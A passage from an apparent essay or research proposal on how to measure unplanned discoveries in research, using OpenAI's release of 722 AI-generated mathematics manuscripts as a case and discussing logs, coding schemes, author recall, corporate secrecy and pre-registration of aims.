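AI systems that do research produce a record of this kind automatically, because someone has to give them a task before they can produce a result. The largest example so far is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it was given.

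The number of failed attempts is rarely known. In August OpenAI released solutions to ten problems, each costing less than $2,000, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The following month AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, asked companies in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) to publish that number, explain how they chose the problems, and publish the prompts for each result.

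The 9 per cent is a success rate, however, so it is little help in estimating how many findings were unplanned. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. If the prompt stated the problem, the target was fixed in advance, so any solution counts as planned. If the model came across something valuable while failing at one of the other 3,600 or so problems, a list organised by solved problem would probably leave it out.

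Outsiders also can't check the logs for such findings, because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues mention one possible by-product. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, and a wider family of functions have no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. The proof also rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that mathematicians had long wanted to exclude. But that exclusion follows from the main result, so it is weak evidence of an unplanned discovery.

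Some of the results may have been unexpected even though their targets were planned. Seventy-eight of the 372 are counterexamples, which show that a general statement is false, and some may have surprised mathematicians who believed the statement. Nobody recorded beforehand what experts expected for each problem. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the pace of the model's progress surprised the company's own mathematicians, but they were surprised by how quickly it solved problems, not by the answers themselves.

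To measure unplanned findings, a company would have to keep complete logs, including those of failed attempts, and have coders read a random sample for anything valuable that did not answer the original task. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) divides a serendipitous discovery by a computer system into six phases: perception, attention, interest, explanation, bridge and valuation. The coders could organize their notes by these phases. In the rabbit case, Kellner got as far as interest, while Thomas went on to explain the floppy ears. The coded logs would show how often a system noticed something odd and at which phase it stopped pursuing it.

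Coders could still miss a finding that they didn't understand. Corneli and colleagues quote de la Maza's worry that a system's greatest discovery might go unnoticed because no human could recognise it. They also discuss van Andel's objection that programmed serendipity is no longer serendipity. They agree that nobody can produce serendipity on demand, but think that a system's design can make it more likely. Coders can count unplanned findings without settling this disagreement, because they need only compare the task with what the system found.

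An AI system may also set tasks for itself. A system asked to prove one theorem may try to prove dozens of smaller statements on the way. If coders treated each of these as a new aim, nearly everything the system found would look planned. They should judge whether a discovery was planned by the task that a person set, and record the system's own aims separately.

### Cost, memory, secrecy and changed behaviour

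If each discovery took 20 hours, including the file, two interviews and the coding, 246 discoveries would take about 4,900 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The 62 discoveries needed for a 10-point margin would take about nine months. The comparison papers would take more time, though a well-tested language model could do much of their coding. Starting with 62 discoveries would make sense, since that is enough to tell a share of 20 per cent from one of 50.

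Authors' memories are a more serious problem, but the study could measure how unreliable they are. Where a discovery has a dated plan on file, the interviewer could ask its authors about their original aim before showing them the plan, then count how often they were wrong and in which direction. If 10 of 50 authors described the eventual finding as their aim when the plan gave a different one, the study could use that result to adjust the answers of authors with no plan on file. The adjustment would be rough, because teams that keep written plans may also remember them better.

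Secrecy could weaken the estimate most, because companies made many of the major discoveries in deep learning. If 60 of the 150 discoveries came from companies that refused to take part and whose researchers could not talk, the gap between the lower and upper limits would be at least 40 percentage points. A company might accept a coder who reads its files on site and releases only the answers. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each project's aim, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but would no longer match if anyone changed it. The company would eventually have to reveal the aims behind all the fingerprints, because otherwise it could register many aims and reveal only the convenient ones. OpenAI's release suggests that outside pressure gets companies to disclose some of this information. The company said it drew on the mathematicians' advice, and it published the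 number of problems attempted and the average computing time, but it published the reasoning behind only ten results.

Registration could also change the research it is meant to measure. Researchers who expect someone to check their aims may write vague ones that cover any outcome, so fewer discoveries would count as unplanned. Others might stick to their plan and ignore an odd result, which would also lower the unplanned share, and some discoveries would be missed. It would help to keep the statements away from funders and managers, limit their length, and let teams add a dated change of aim at any time.

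The study could also test for the effect directly by randomly choosing half of the volunteering teams to register their aims, and later interviewing all the teams about how their projects went. If the registered teams reported far fewer departures from their plans, registration would probably have changed how they worked or how they described their work.
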